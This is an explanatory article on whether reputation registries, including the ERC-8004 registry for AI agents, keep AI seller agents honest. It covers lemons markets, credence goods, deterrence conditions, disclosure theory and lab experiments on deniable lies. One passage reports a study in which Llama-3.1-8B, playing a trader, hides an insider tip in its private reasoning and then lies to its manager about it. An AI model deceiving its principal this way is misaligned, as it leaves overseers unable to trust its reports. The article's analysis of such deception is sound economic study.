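# Reputation Penalties and Honesty in Markets of AI Agents

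## How a reputation registry works in a market of AI agents

AI agents are software systems that search, negotiate, buy and sell for a person or firm, called the principal, who keeps any profit. When two agents meet, they often have no shared history, and the seller usually knows more about the goods than the buyer. One remedy is a reputation registry, a shared record that links reports about past conduct to an identity, so that a buyer can look up a seller before paying. A seller suffers a reputation penalty when its standing in the record falls and buyers go elsewhere as a result. Designers hope that the prospect of this penalty will keep sellers honest. Economists have long studied the idea among human traders, and a public registry for AI agents, ERC-8004, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

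### One sale with hidden quality

Suppose a small firm's agent wants a used graphics card, the kind of processor that runs AI models, and another agent offers one for $1,000. The seller's agent has the card's operating log, so it knows whether the card was used lightly or kept overheating over the past two years. The buyer's agent has only the listing. The seller's agent can lie about the card's history, which is misrepresentation if the history matters to the buyer. Alternatively, it can withhold the log because the buyer would decline the card after reading it, which is strategic omission.

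The money this buyer loses is only part of the damage. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality affects a whole market, using used cars as its example. The same proportions can be applied to graphics cards. Suppose each card is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every card should then be sold, because a buyer values it more than its owner does. But buyers can't tell the cards apart, so all of them sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, owners whose cards are worth more than that keep them. The cards still on offer are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more owners withdraw, and the average card on offer is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average card on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner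 and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody trades.

An honest owner can say that a good card is good, but the owner of a bad card can make the same claim. Akerlof therefore counted the cost of dishonesty as both what cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business that never takes place. In this example, that lost business averages $500 per card.

Whether the market collapses completely depends on how much more buyers value the cards than owners do. If buyers valued them at more than twice what the owners did, trade would survive even with quality hidden. Akerlof himself said that he chose cars as his example for ease of understanding, not realism. More generally, the owners of the best goods leave first, because they are offered a common price based on average quality.

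Akerlof also argued that when buyers judge goods by a statistic about the whole market, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, and the seller who supplied it gets very little. A registry is meant to fix this by replacing the market-wide statistic with one about each seller.

### What buyers are able to report

The record consists of what buyers found out, so it matters when, if ever, they can find it out, and economists sort goods on this basis. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, while wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns only by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) uses both examples and credits a third category, the credence good, to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The buyer cannot judge the quality of a credence good even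 after using it. Repair work is the standard case, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adds the taxi ride, where a stranger to the city can't tell whether the driver took the long way round.

The graphics card is mostly an experience good. A card that has overheated for two years will probably show it within weeks, and the buyer can then file an informative report. Suppose instead that the agent sells a security audit of some software, and the audit finds nothing wrong. The software may be sound, or the auditor may have barely looked. The buyer is satisfied either way and files a positive report, so a registry could accumulate many sincere but misleading reports about worthless audits.

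Competition may not prevent fraud in markets for credence goods. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a market in which only the customers know their own search costs and patience, and found no equilibrium without fraud. This theoretical result gives no estimate of how much fraud to expect from AI sellers. Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. An agent that can easily rerun a calculation can check work that a human customer would have to take on trust.

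### Informing buyers and punishing sellers

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a reputation mechanism as both a source of information and a way of imposing penalties. On eBay, accumulated feedback lets strangers estimate how a seller will behave, and sellers with strong histories can charge more. Uber's ratings can also lead to a penalty, since a driver whose average falls below the company's threshold may lose access to the platform.

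A record can inform buyers about a seller that is incapable of changing its ways, since they can avoid it. Punishing the seller does more than this only if the agent or its principal weighs the lost trade and decides to behave differently. The two jobs, informing buyers and punishing sellers, are also in some tension. The Beta Reputation System, one of the best-known scoring methods, assumes that a seller's behaviour follows a fixed probability distribution over time, as Hu and colleagues point out. A seller that responds to penalties violates that assumption, and so does one that builds up a good record to exploit it later. Hu and colleagues doubt that language-model agents suit either job, partly because an operator can swap the model or the instructions behind an unchanged name.

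### The parts of a registry

A registry needs an identity to attach reports to, a rule about who may report, a format for reports, a way to turn reports into a score, and someone who acts on the score. ERC-8004 is a useful example because its designers settled some of these and deliberately left others open.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025 to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without prior trust. It uses small programs called smart contracts, which run on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. A fuller draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, sets out three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a handle, the Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients, and the Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum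 on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the system up to 13 May and found no working Validation Registry on any of the three main chains they examined.

An ERC-8004 identity is a numbered token with a pointer to a registration file, where the owner lists the agent's name, its purpose and the addresses at which other software can reach it. The owner can leave the pointer empty, and can sell or give away the token along with its reputation.

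The rule on who may leave feedback changed between draft and launch. In the draft that Ethereum published, an agent accepting a task had to sign an authorisation allowing that client to leave feedback. This would have excluded people who had never hired the agent, but it would also have given sellers some say over who could criticise them. The deployed contract has no such step. According to Xiong and colleagues, any address except the agent's registered owner or operator can rate an agent, even without having bought anything. This lets dissatisfied customers leave ratings that a seller would rather block, but it also allows false ratings.

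The deployed version also has a looser format than the draft, which used a score from 0 to 100. It accepts almost any positive or negative number, along with two free-text tags to indicate what the number measures. Reviewers have used the number for star ratings, response times and, in 732 records on one chain, revenue. They may use different scales even under the same tag. Xiong and colleagues found that under "review" on Ethereum, some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100. A reviewer may attach proof of payment or a link to a task, but between 98.7% and 100% of feedback, depending on the chain, has neither. Reviewers can revoke a report, which marks it without deleting it, and anyone can append a reply. For instance, a seller can show that it gave a refund.

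The Validation Registry would matter most for credence goods, where the client's opinion is least informative. A validator might repeat the agent's computation with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the program it claimed to run. But under the draft, only the agent's owner or operator can request a check. A seller with something to hide can choose not to request one, so the registry will do little unless buyers learn to distrust sellers who never request checks.

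### From reports to a score

Two simple rules show how much hangs on the choice of formula.

The first is the share of positive reports within a recent window, say the last 20. A seller with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 90%. Its next bad report pushes the oldest one out of the window. If the oldest was good, the score falls to 17/20, or 85%. After another 20 honest sales, each with a good report, the bad report no longer affects the score.

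The beta rule uses a seller's whole history. A seller with *s* good and *f* bad reports scores (*s*+1)/(*s*+*f*+2), which is the share of good reports after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to the record. A newcomer scores 1/2, and the seller with 18 good and 2 bad reports scores 19/22, or about 0.86. The formula comes from the beta distribution. If a buyer starts out thinking every rate of good sales is equally likely and updates on the reports by Bayes' rule, the score is the probability the buyer assigns to the next sale going well.

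Here is what one more bad report does to three sellers, assuming again that any report leaving the window is a good one.

| Record so far | Share of last 20 reports | Beta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 100% → 50% | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 90% → 85% | 0.86 → 0.83 |
| 198 good, 2 bad (both recent) | 90% → 85% | 0.985 → 0.980 |

The beta rule informs buyers better when records are thin, because it doesn't rank a seller with one happy customer above a seller with 198. But it punishes established sellers only weakly. The third seller loses half a percentage point for its latest lie, compared with five points under the window rule. The window rule's larger penalty disappears completely once the lie falls outside the window. Both rules ignore the size of the sale, so a lie about a $10,000 contract counts the same as a lie about a $1 contract, and a patient seller could earn good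 reports on small sales and then lie about a large one.

ERC-8004 uses neither rule. Its contract stores the reports and returns a plain average, but only over reviewers the reader names. According to the documentation for one software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, this list must not be empty, because an average over everybody invites spam and fake reviewers. So a buyer's agent has to decide which reviewers to trust before it can get an average. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialist services to take over this work, including scoring agencies, networks of auditors and insurance pools.

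The standard doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result, and it provides no fine, suspension or exclusion for a badly rated agent. Slashing, the seizure of money that someone has staked, comes up only in connection with validation, and even there Ethereum places it outside the registry's scope. Any penalty has to come from buyers who read the record and choose another seller, and they may well disagree. If two buyers' agents both require a score of at least 0.95, the one using the window rule will refuse to deal with the third seller in the table, while the one using the beta rule will go ahead. Uber sets both the threshold and the consequence, so its drivers know roughly what will happen if they are rated badly. A seller on ERC-8004 can't know this without knowing how its future customers will read the record.

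### How much of ERC-8004 is in use

By 13 May 2026, owners had registered 173,473 agents on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. That total is a poor measure of how many agents are trading. The figures below come from Xiong and colleagues, and the percentages in the fourth column are calculated from their counts.

| Chain | Registered agents | Valid file and a declared service | Agents with feedback | Feedback records | Reviewers |
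|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 1,559 (5%) | 3,058 | 618 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 4,310 (5%) | 29,444 | 76 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 28,592 (56%) | 122,798 | 3,073 |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations have a valid file that names a service, and even those services may not respond at the listed address. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations have never had a file. Some of these have innocent explanations, because people reserve names early and platforms register identities in bulk to hand out to their users. But few of the registrations without a file seem likely to get one, since the great majority of agents that got a file after registration did so within a day.

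*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes the first 10,000 agents, which owners registered within 7.7 hours on launch day. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had a pointer to a file, and Liu could retrieve and read the file for only 72. Yet 628 agents had received feedback, and a single address had written 65.8% of it.

The same mismatch appears on a larger scale on Base, where 56% of agents have feedback but only 15% have a valid file with a declared service. Another quarter have files that fail the standard's format test, though some of those agents may work. Even if all of them worked, thousands of agents would have ratings but no visible service. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the feedback on Base to coordinated reviewers.

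It is also unclear how much of this feedback agents give each other. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, finds that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that feedback between registered agents is rare. An unregistered AI buyer would also look like an ordinary wallet, so the analysis may understate the agents' share. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on more than one chain, so an agent's record on one chain is currently a poor guide to its score on another.

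Sellers with genuine reports have few of them. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two. Two good reports earn 100% under the window rule and 0.75 under the beta rule, but neither score should reassure a buyer with much at stake. So far, the stakes are small. Xiong and colleagues traced payments on Base to the agents whose wallets they could identify, and the median agent had received 70 cents. They left to later work the question of whether manipulated scores cause anyone a financial loss, and their data can't show whether a bad report has ever made an ERC-8004 agent lose a customer.

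## When the threat of a bad record makes honesty pay

A seller deciding whether to lie has to compare what it gains from the lie today with the sales it may lose later. Suppose an agent sells lists of business addresses for $10 each. A list costs $6 to supply if the agent checks every address and $4 if it doesn't, so the agent earns $4 on an honest sale and $6 when it passes off an unchecked list as checked. Buyers find out only after paying, when their letters come back.

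### The deterrence condition

The lie brings the seller a one-time gain g, here $2, and ends up in the registry with probability p. If it does, buyers shun the seller, which then loses its honest profit v, here $4, in every later round. The seller gives the next round a weight δ relative to this one. This weight is between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that the next round never happens.

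A shunned seller loses δv in the next round, δ²v in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). It faces this loss with probability p, so a single lie does not pay if

g ≤ p·δ·v/(1−δ).

Solving for δ gives δ ≥ g/(g+pv). If the registry records every lie, honesty pays when δ is at least 2/(2+4), or 1/3. If it records only 30% of them, the threshold rises to 2/(2+1.2), or 0.625. If δ is the chance of another sale, a seller at that threshold can expect 5/3 more sales on average. Its expected loss from lying is then 0.3 × 5/3 × $4 = $2, the same as its gain from the lie.

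The same condition determines whether a seller does better by being honest permanently or by lying in every round until the registry catches it. Permanent honesty is worth v/(1−δ), and lying until caught is worth (v+g)/(1−δ(1−p)). At the threshold of 0.625, both are worth about $10.67.

The result depends on several assumptions. Klein and Leffler (1981) spelled out most of them in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, which studies how repeat business can enforce promises that courts will not.

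- All buyers learn of a recorded lie before the next round, and they shun the seller for good. If half of them ignore the record, v falls to $2 and the second threshold rises to 0.77. Whether AI buyers do heed a record is a question for experiments.
- Honest sellers keep a clean record, so there are no false complaints.
- The seller can't return under a new name, and nobody knows in advance which sale will be its last.
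- A shunned seller earns nothing. In practice it could still sell search goods, and v should be reduced by whatever it would earn that way.
- The seller cares only about profit. An agent that refuses to lie on principle will be honest even when the condition fails, while one that ignores future trade may lie even when it holds.
- Every sale offers the same gain from lying. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.3, the registry deters lies worth up to $10.80. A seller that receives an unusually large order, on which a lie would earn $50, will lie.

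Delay also weakens the penalty for lying. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputations can work only imperfectly, because they reward good quality with a lag. Suppose the registry records every lie, but only after five sales. Once the seller has told one lie, it has nothing more to lose, so it will lie in all five. Honesty then requires δ⁵ ≥ 1/3, which raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.80. An AI agent may close hundreds of sales before buyers learn of its first lie. That delay matters a great deal if its principal plans to run it for a week, and hardly at all if it expects to trade for years.

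### Why honest sellers need a margin worth protecting

Now suppose a price war cuts the price of a list from $10 to $7. An honest seller earns $1 per sale and a dishonest one earns $3. The gain from lying is still $2, because the seller saves the same amount by skipping the checking whatever the price. But the seller now has only $1 per round to lose, so with 30% of lies recorded, the threshold rises to about 0.87.

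| Profit lost per round with a bad record | Threshold for δ if every lie is recorded | Threshold for δ if 30% are |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (original price) | 0.33 | 0.625 |
| $2 (original price, half the buyers ignore the record) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| $1 (price war) | 0.67 | 0.87 |

If the price falls to $6, the honest seller only covers its costs, and no δ below 1 is high enough to keep it honest. Klein and Leffler's central result is that firms would cheat at the perfectly competitive price even if buyers shared information freely and everybody heard of a lie by the next period. Buyers who foresee this won't pay for quality that they can't check before buying, so nobody is deceived, but the better product disappears from the market.

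The condition also sets a minimum margin, v ≥ g(1−δ)/(pδ). If δ is 0.8 and the registry records 30% of lies, this minimum is $1.67, so buyers must pay at least $7.67 for a list that costs $6 to supply. If the registry recorded every lie, the minimum price would fall to $6.50. Better records therefore save buyers money even in a market where everyone is already honest. Klein and Leffler compared the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what they were promised. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise derived a premium that deters sellers from cutting quality, and added that this premium repays them for investing in a reputation.

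A premium like this would normally attract rivals who charge less. In Klein and Leffler's model, undercutting wins no customers, because buyers know the sellers' costs and realise that a seller charging too little has no reason to stay honest. Rivals compete instead by spending money on things that become worthless if they cheat, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending absorbs the profit and works like collateral. Buyers who don't know sellers' costs can treat conspicuous spending, including advertising, as evidence that a seller has something to lose.

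The argument depends on buyers distrusting prices that seem too low. A purchasing agent told to take the cheapest offer from any seller with a clean record would accept them. If most buyers used such agents, competition would push v towards zero, and a clean record would no longer be worth protecting.

A dishonest seller may also try to sell far more than usual before its lies appear on its record. If it can sell ten unchecked lists in one round at the original price, it earns $60 where an honest seller would earn $4. Honesty then pays only if δ is at least 0.93, even if the registry records every lie. At an interest rate of 5% per period, some price premium will be large enough to keep firms honest as long as a cheating firm doesn't increase its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise produce. Klein and Leffler expected most producers' costs to rise steeply well before output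 grew enough to rule out any such premium, so they didn't think these surges would often defeat the mechanism. Their argument is weaker for a seller of digital goods, which can copy an unchecked list at almost no cost and may be limited only by demand.

Paying a premium isn't always the best way to get honest service. MacLeod compares ways of enforcing incomplete contracts. He shows that repeat purchase is not in general the most efficient, and that performance pay and better law can often increase total output.

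### How a shared record replaces repeated dealing

A buyer who comes back every week can punish a bad seller by going elsewhere, even without a registry. AI agents that find each other through a search may never meet again, so they may not have this option. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the same problem among medieval merchants. In the model, two traders earn 1 each if both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss.

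They proved that honest trade can last even if no two traders meet regularly, provided that traders are patient enough and each knows whether the current partner cheated last time. They also proved that if traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a partner's past, everybody cheats every time in equilibrium. A shared record can supply the missing information about partners' past behavior.

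But traders also need a reason to use the record. Looking up a partner takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to other people, because cheating becomes riskier when everyone checks. Reporting a cheater has the same problem, because the victim has already lost the money and the report mainly protects strangers.

The model's solution is a judge, inspired by the Law Merchant, the commercial code that merchants' own judges administered. Before trading, a merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. A merchant who paid for this query and is then cheated can complain, at a cost of C. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages, J, to a victim who was honest. No police force can make the cheat pay, but the judge records any refusal, and merchants don't deal honestly with someone who has an unpaid judgment.

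This gives traders a reason to do each of the things that the system needs. They look up their partners because otherwise they can't complain, and a partner who knows this will cheat them. They report because the damages at least cover the cost of complaining. A cheat pays up as long as paying costs less than losing all future trade. For all this to work, future trade has to be worth at least as much as the damages cost the cheat, and the damages have to cost the cheat at least as much as cheating gained:

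(1−Q)·δ/(1−δ) ≥ cost of paying the damages ≥ α−1.

With g = α−1, v = 1−Q and p = 1, the two ends of this chain give the deterrence condition again, except that the cost of looking people up is subtracted from the profit on honest trade.

The system can work under fairly harsh conditions. In one case Milgrom and colleagues calculated, cheating earns seven times the honest profit, a query costs a third of that profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Merchants still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9.

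ERC-8004 lacks most of these mechanisms. Anyone can complain without having looked up the seller first, nobody determines whether the complaint is true, and a victim who reports receives no damages. The value of p therefore depends on how many buyers report without being paid to. If 60% of buyers notice that their list was unchecked and half of those report it, p is 0.3, as in the running example.

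Fear of retaliation can reduce reporting further. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, cites work by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels on eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers disproportionately rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. This is probably why eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings in 2008.

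The record keeper can also abuse the position. A judge might threaten to invent an unpaid judgment unless a merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which this threat fails. A merchant who pays once expects endless demands, so merchants refuse, and the judge loses a fee by making the threat. They thought it would be harder to stop a merchant who had cheated from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment.

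The Champagne fairs, major international markets in twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, partly inspired the model, but the historical account is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public, not private, institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and imprisoned merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a record can keep traders honest with no authority behind it, although the model's logic doesn't depend on them.

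### Whether a community can manage without records

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that contagion can sometimes sustain cooperation in a community whose members know only what has happened to them personally. A trader who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, the new victims do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the trader who started it. Traders stay honest to avoid setting off this collapse.

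Large markets can't rely on contagion, because it takes longer to reach the original cheat as the population grows, and a given level of patience eventually isn't enough. Contagion also fits buying and selling poorly, since a buyer who has just received one bad list still expects the next seller to be honest and so has no reason to stop buying. Wolitzky describes a more serious weakness that he and Takuo Sugaya found. Suppose each trader has a small, independent chance of being someone who always cheats. If partners can't recognise each other, cooperation almost disappears once the population is large enough, however patient the other traders are. The same happens when traders do recognise each other, if any two of them meet too rarely. It would be unwise to assume that a market open to anyone's software has no traders who always cheat.

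Kandori's other main result is more encouraging for registries. A community can sustain honest trade if each member carries a visible label, such as a reputation or a licence. How much the label must contain depends on how traders punish each other. If they punish a cheat by cheating it in return, a list of each trader's own past actions is often too little, because it doesn't distinguish a trader who punished a cheat from one who cheated an honest partner. The record must then also include what the partner did. This matters much less when traders punish by refusing to trade, since nobody is tempted to refuse a partner they expect to be honest. Buyers who avoid bad sellers can therefore manage with a record of what each seller did.

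### When buyers are unsure what kind of seller they face

So far, everyone has known that the seller is out for profit, and buyers have treated a bad record as a signal to stop buying. But buyers may be unable to tell whether an AI seller runs on a model that won't lie for money or one that will lie whenever it pays. A profit-seeking seller then has a reason to imitate an honest one, because buyers will trust it for as long as they think it might be honest.

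Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, developed this idea in 1982. One standard case was a chain store facing a series of possible rivals. If the rivals think the store may be the sort that always fights newcomers, even a store that would rather avoid a fight can gain by fighting the early ones.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) asked how long such a reputation can last. An example in a working version of their paper fits a seller well once the labels are changed. In each round, the seller does careful or careless work and a new buyer places a large or small order. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

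| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work always earns the seller 1 more than careful work. The buyer prefers a large order only if the chance of careful work is above one half. Later buyers can't see what the seller did, but they see a public report. Suppose the report is good 90% of the time after careful work and 30% of the time after careless work. If buyers know that the seller wants only profit, even a very patient seller can average at most about 1.83 per round, and may average only 1. If buyers think there is some chance, however small, that the seller is always careful, a sufficiently patient seller can count on an average as close to 2 as you like.

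Cripps and colleagues proved that this advantage is temporary. If buyers expected a profit-seeking seller to do careful work every time, they couldn't learn from a report which type of seller they faced. A bad report then wouldn't change their opinion, so the seller would have no reason to take care. A profit-seeking seller must therefore do careless work some of the time. Its reports are then slightly worse than those of a seller that is always careful, and over a long enough period buyers learn that it is profit-seeking.

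This result depends on noise in the reports. If buyers could see exactly what the seller had done, one careless job would reveal its type, and that threat could keep it careful forever. When reports are noisy, a bad one might be bad luck, so buyers who already have a long record barely react to it, just as an established seller's score barely moves under the beta rule. Each lie does almost no harm to such a seller's reputation, but many small lies eventually reveal its type.

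A seller whose type is known may still behave well some of the time. In the example, if δ is above about 0.83, there is an equilibrium in which the seller does careful work half the time indefinitely, because good reports keep bringing in larger orders. Only the extra benefit that came from the buyers' doubt about its type fades.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the seller, such as changes in the seller's type over time. AI agents meet this condition because an operator can swap the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. This makes old reports a worse guide, as Hu and colleagues object, but it also gives new reports more weight. A buyer who thinks the model may have changed last week will take seriously a bad report that would otherwise look like bad luck, so the seller has more to lose from its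 next lie.

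## Lies, misleading truths and strategic omission

The deterrence condition uses a single number, p, for the chance that the registry records a lie. In practice this chance depends on how the seller deceives the buyer. A seller that claims a faulty machine works is easier to catch than one that doesn't mention the fault, even if both gain the same amount. If a registry penalises only false claims, a seller can keep a clean record while hiding faults from buyers.

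### One car sold four ways

Suppose an agent offers a used car for $9,000. The gearbox is failing and would cost $2,500 to repair, so a buyer who knew about it would pay at most $6,500. The sale might go in any of these ways:

- A lie: the agent has a mechanic's report from March that describes the fault, and it writes, "The gearbox is in good condition."
- A misleading truth: the agent has the same report and writes, "A mechanic went over the gearbox in March." This is true, but most buyers will take it to mean that the mechanic found nothing wrong.
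- A strategic omission: the agent has the same report, describes the engine, the tyres and the paintwork, and doesn't mention the gearbox.
- An honest error: the mechanic missed the fault and reported a healthy gearbox, and the agent writes, "The gearbox is in good condition."

The lie and the honest error are both misrepresentations, because both state, in the same words, something false that matters to the buyer. They differ in what the seller believed. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, adopt the economist Joel Sobel's definition of a lie as "a statement that the speaker believes is false". It's debatable whether software believes anything, so a registry could instead check whether the agent had information that contradicted its statement.

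In all four cases the gearbox fails two weeks later and the buyer files the same complaint. A registry would need much more than the complaint to tell the cases apart.

| Case | What the registry would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Lie | What the agent claimed, the state of the gearbox on the day of sale, and that the agent had the report |
| Misleading truth | The same facts, and what a reasonable buyer would conclude from the claim |
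| Strategic omission | That the agent had the report, that it never passed on the fault, and that the fault would have changed the buyer's decision |
| Honest error | What the agent claimed, the state of the gearbox, and that nothing the seller had contradicted the claim |

AI agents negotiate in writing and a platform can save every message, so it is easy to establish what the seller said. It is harder to establish what the seller knew, or that an omitted fact mattered. Every seller leaves out thousands of facts about a car, nearly all of them trivial, and whether the others matter depends on the buyer. A dealer who wants the car for its doors and windows won't care about the gearbox.

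A registry could penalise every false claim, including honest errors, so that it need not determine what the seller knew. That would be simpler and would give sellers a reason to check their claims first, but it would also take trade away from honest sellers who relied on a mechanic's mistake. If the registry excuses honest errors, however, a principal could keep the March report out of the agent's files, and the agent would then sincerely tell buyers that it knows of no fault. To prevent this, the registry has to count what the principal knew as well as what the agent knew.

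A seller can also move from omission to lying within a single conversation. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays a trader who buys shares after a confidential tip about a merger. In its private reasoning it plans to leave out the tip, and its report to its manager mentions only public market data. When the manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies that it relied solely on public data. The paper classes the whole exchange as concealment by omission, but the last answer is false, so it is a lie by the definitions used here. This is a single transcript from an old model, but it suggests that asking a direct question about the gearbox would be a simple precaution for buyers. A seller that has to answer can no longer hide the fault just by leaving it out.

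### Why silence can give a seller away

The economic argument that omission should hardly ever work goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 or $8,000 to buyers, with equal probability. Every seller has an inspection report that proves their car's value. Sellers can show the report for free or stay silent, but they can't forge one.

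Suppose equal numbers of cars are worth 20, 40, 60 and 80. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50, so sellers with cars worth 80 would get more by showing their reports. The average silent car would then be worth 40, so sellers with cars worth 60 would show their reports too. That would lower the average to 30, and sellers with cars worth 40 would do the same. Buyers would then know that any silent seller has a car worth 20, so omission would gain the seller nothing and would not need a penalty.

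The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has a report and draw the right conclusion when the seller doesn't show it. The first condition holds fairly well for a graphics card that keeps an operating log, since a seller that won't produce the log has probably read it.

### Sellers with nothing to show

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined what happens when buyers can't be sure that the seller has any evidence. Suppose half of the sellers have never had their cars inspected. They have to stay silent, and their cars are worth 50 on average. A seller with a bad inspection result can now stay silent too, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding the result or never had an inspection.

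In equilibrium, sellers with evidence of 60 or 80 show it, and sellers with evidence of 20 or 40 keep quiet. The silent group then consists of the uninspected half of the market, plus an eighth of all sellers with a proven 20 and another eighth with a proven 40. Buyers will pay a silent seller

(½ × 50 + ⅛ × 20 + ⅛ × 40) / (½ + ⅛ + ⅛) ≈ 43.3.

This price is above 40 and below 60, so nobody wants to switch. A seller whose car is worth 20 gets 23.3 more than its value, and a seller whose car is worth 40 gets 3.3 more. Buyers as a group don't overpay, since they have allowed for some concealment in the price, though anyone who buys a car worth 20 loses 23.3. Uninspected sellers also lose, because they receive 43.3 for cars worth 50 on average.

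Concealment doesn't require such a large uninspected group. With these numbers, sellers with a car worth 40 stay silent whenever at least a third of sellers are uninspected. Sellers with a car worth 20 gain from silence if there are any uninspected sellers. Even if only 10% are uninspected, they still get about 29 by staying silent.

The example also shows why a registry can't simply penalise silence. Two thirds of the silent sellers have nothing to disclose. If the registry penalised silent sellers only after their cars turned out to be bad, it would still be wrong half the time, because exactly half of the silent sellers whose cars are worth 20 or 40 didn't know it.

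Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple game in which one player can disclose or withhold private information. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. The informed players' beliefs about how others would react were accurate on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

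In the car example, suppose that every seller has a report but buyers naively pay 50 to anyone who stays silent. Sellers whose cars are worth 20 or 40 will keep quiet, and buyers will pay 50 for cars worth 30 on average. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For an AI buyer, this could mean an instruction to ask for missing reports and to lower its offer if none arrives. Repeated feedback should also be easier to give to software that makes many purchases, as long as someone records how those purchases turned out.

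### Reputation and lies that nobody can prove

A seller can also try to avoid getting caught by choosing its lies carefully. Tergiman and Villeval ran an experiment in Lyon that let people do this. In their main comparison, 162 people played a project manager or an investor for 27 rounds, with real money at stake.

In each round, the manager privately saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of having a star. The manager then announced how many stars there were, truthfully or not, and the investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then drew one of the three cards and showed it to both players. The manager received 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, regardless of the card drawn. Investing returned 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank, while an investor who didn't invest kept the 100.

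A manager who announces three stars is sure to get caught if they have none, because the card will be blank. The chance of getting caught is two thirds if they have one star and one third if they have two. But a manager with no stars or one can safely announce two, because a blank card and a card with a star are both consistent with that. Tergiman and Villeval call this a deniable lie.

In one group, the experimenters paired each manager with a random investor every round, so a bad reputation had no consequences. In the other, each manager kept the same investor throughout. The table shows what managers announced.

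| Stars the manager had | Stars announced | Chance of getting caught | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (truth) | – | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| 0 | 1 or 2 | none | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 0 | 3 | certain | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 (truth) | – | 28.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 2 | none | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| 1 | 3 | two thirds | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2 (truth) | – | 64.8% | 83.1% |
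| 2 | 3 | one third | 34.6% | 16.3% |

Reputation almost eliminated the riskiest lies and roughly halved how often managers told the lie with a one-in-three chance of exposure. It barely changed how often they told lies that nobody could prove.

Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people "simply hide their lies better", substituting deniable lies for detectable ones. The averages in the table don't quite support this. Among managers with one star, the share who announced three fell by 23 percentage points, while the share who told the truth rose by 22 and the share who told the deniable lie rose by only 2. Overall, untrue announcements fell from 50.4% to 30.5%. So reputation made people more honest, but only where dishonesty carried a risk. Some individuals may well have switched from detectable to deniable lies while others stopped lying, a pattern that averages can hide.

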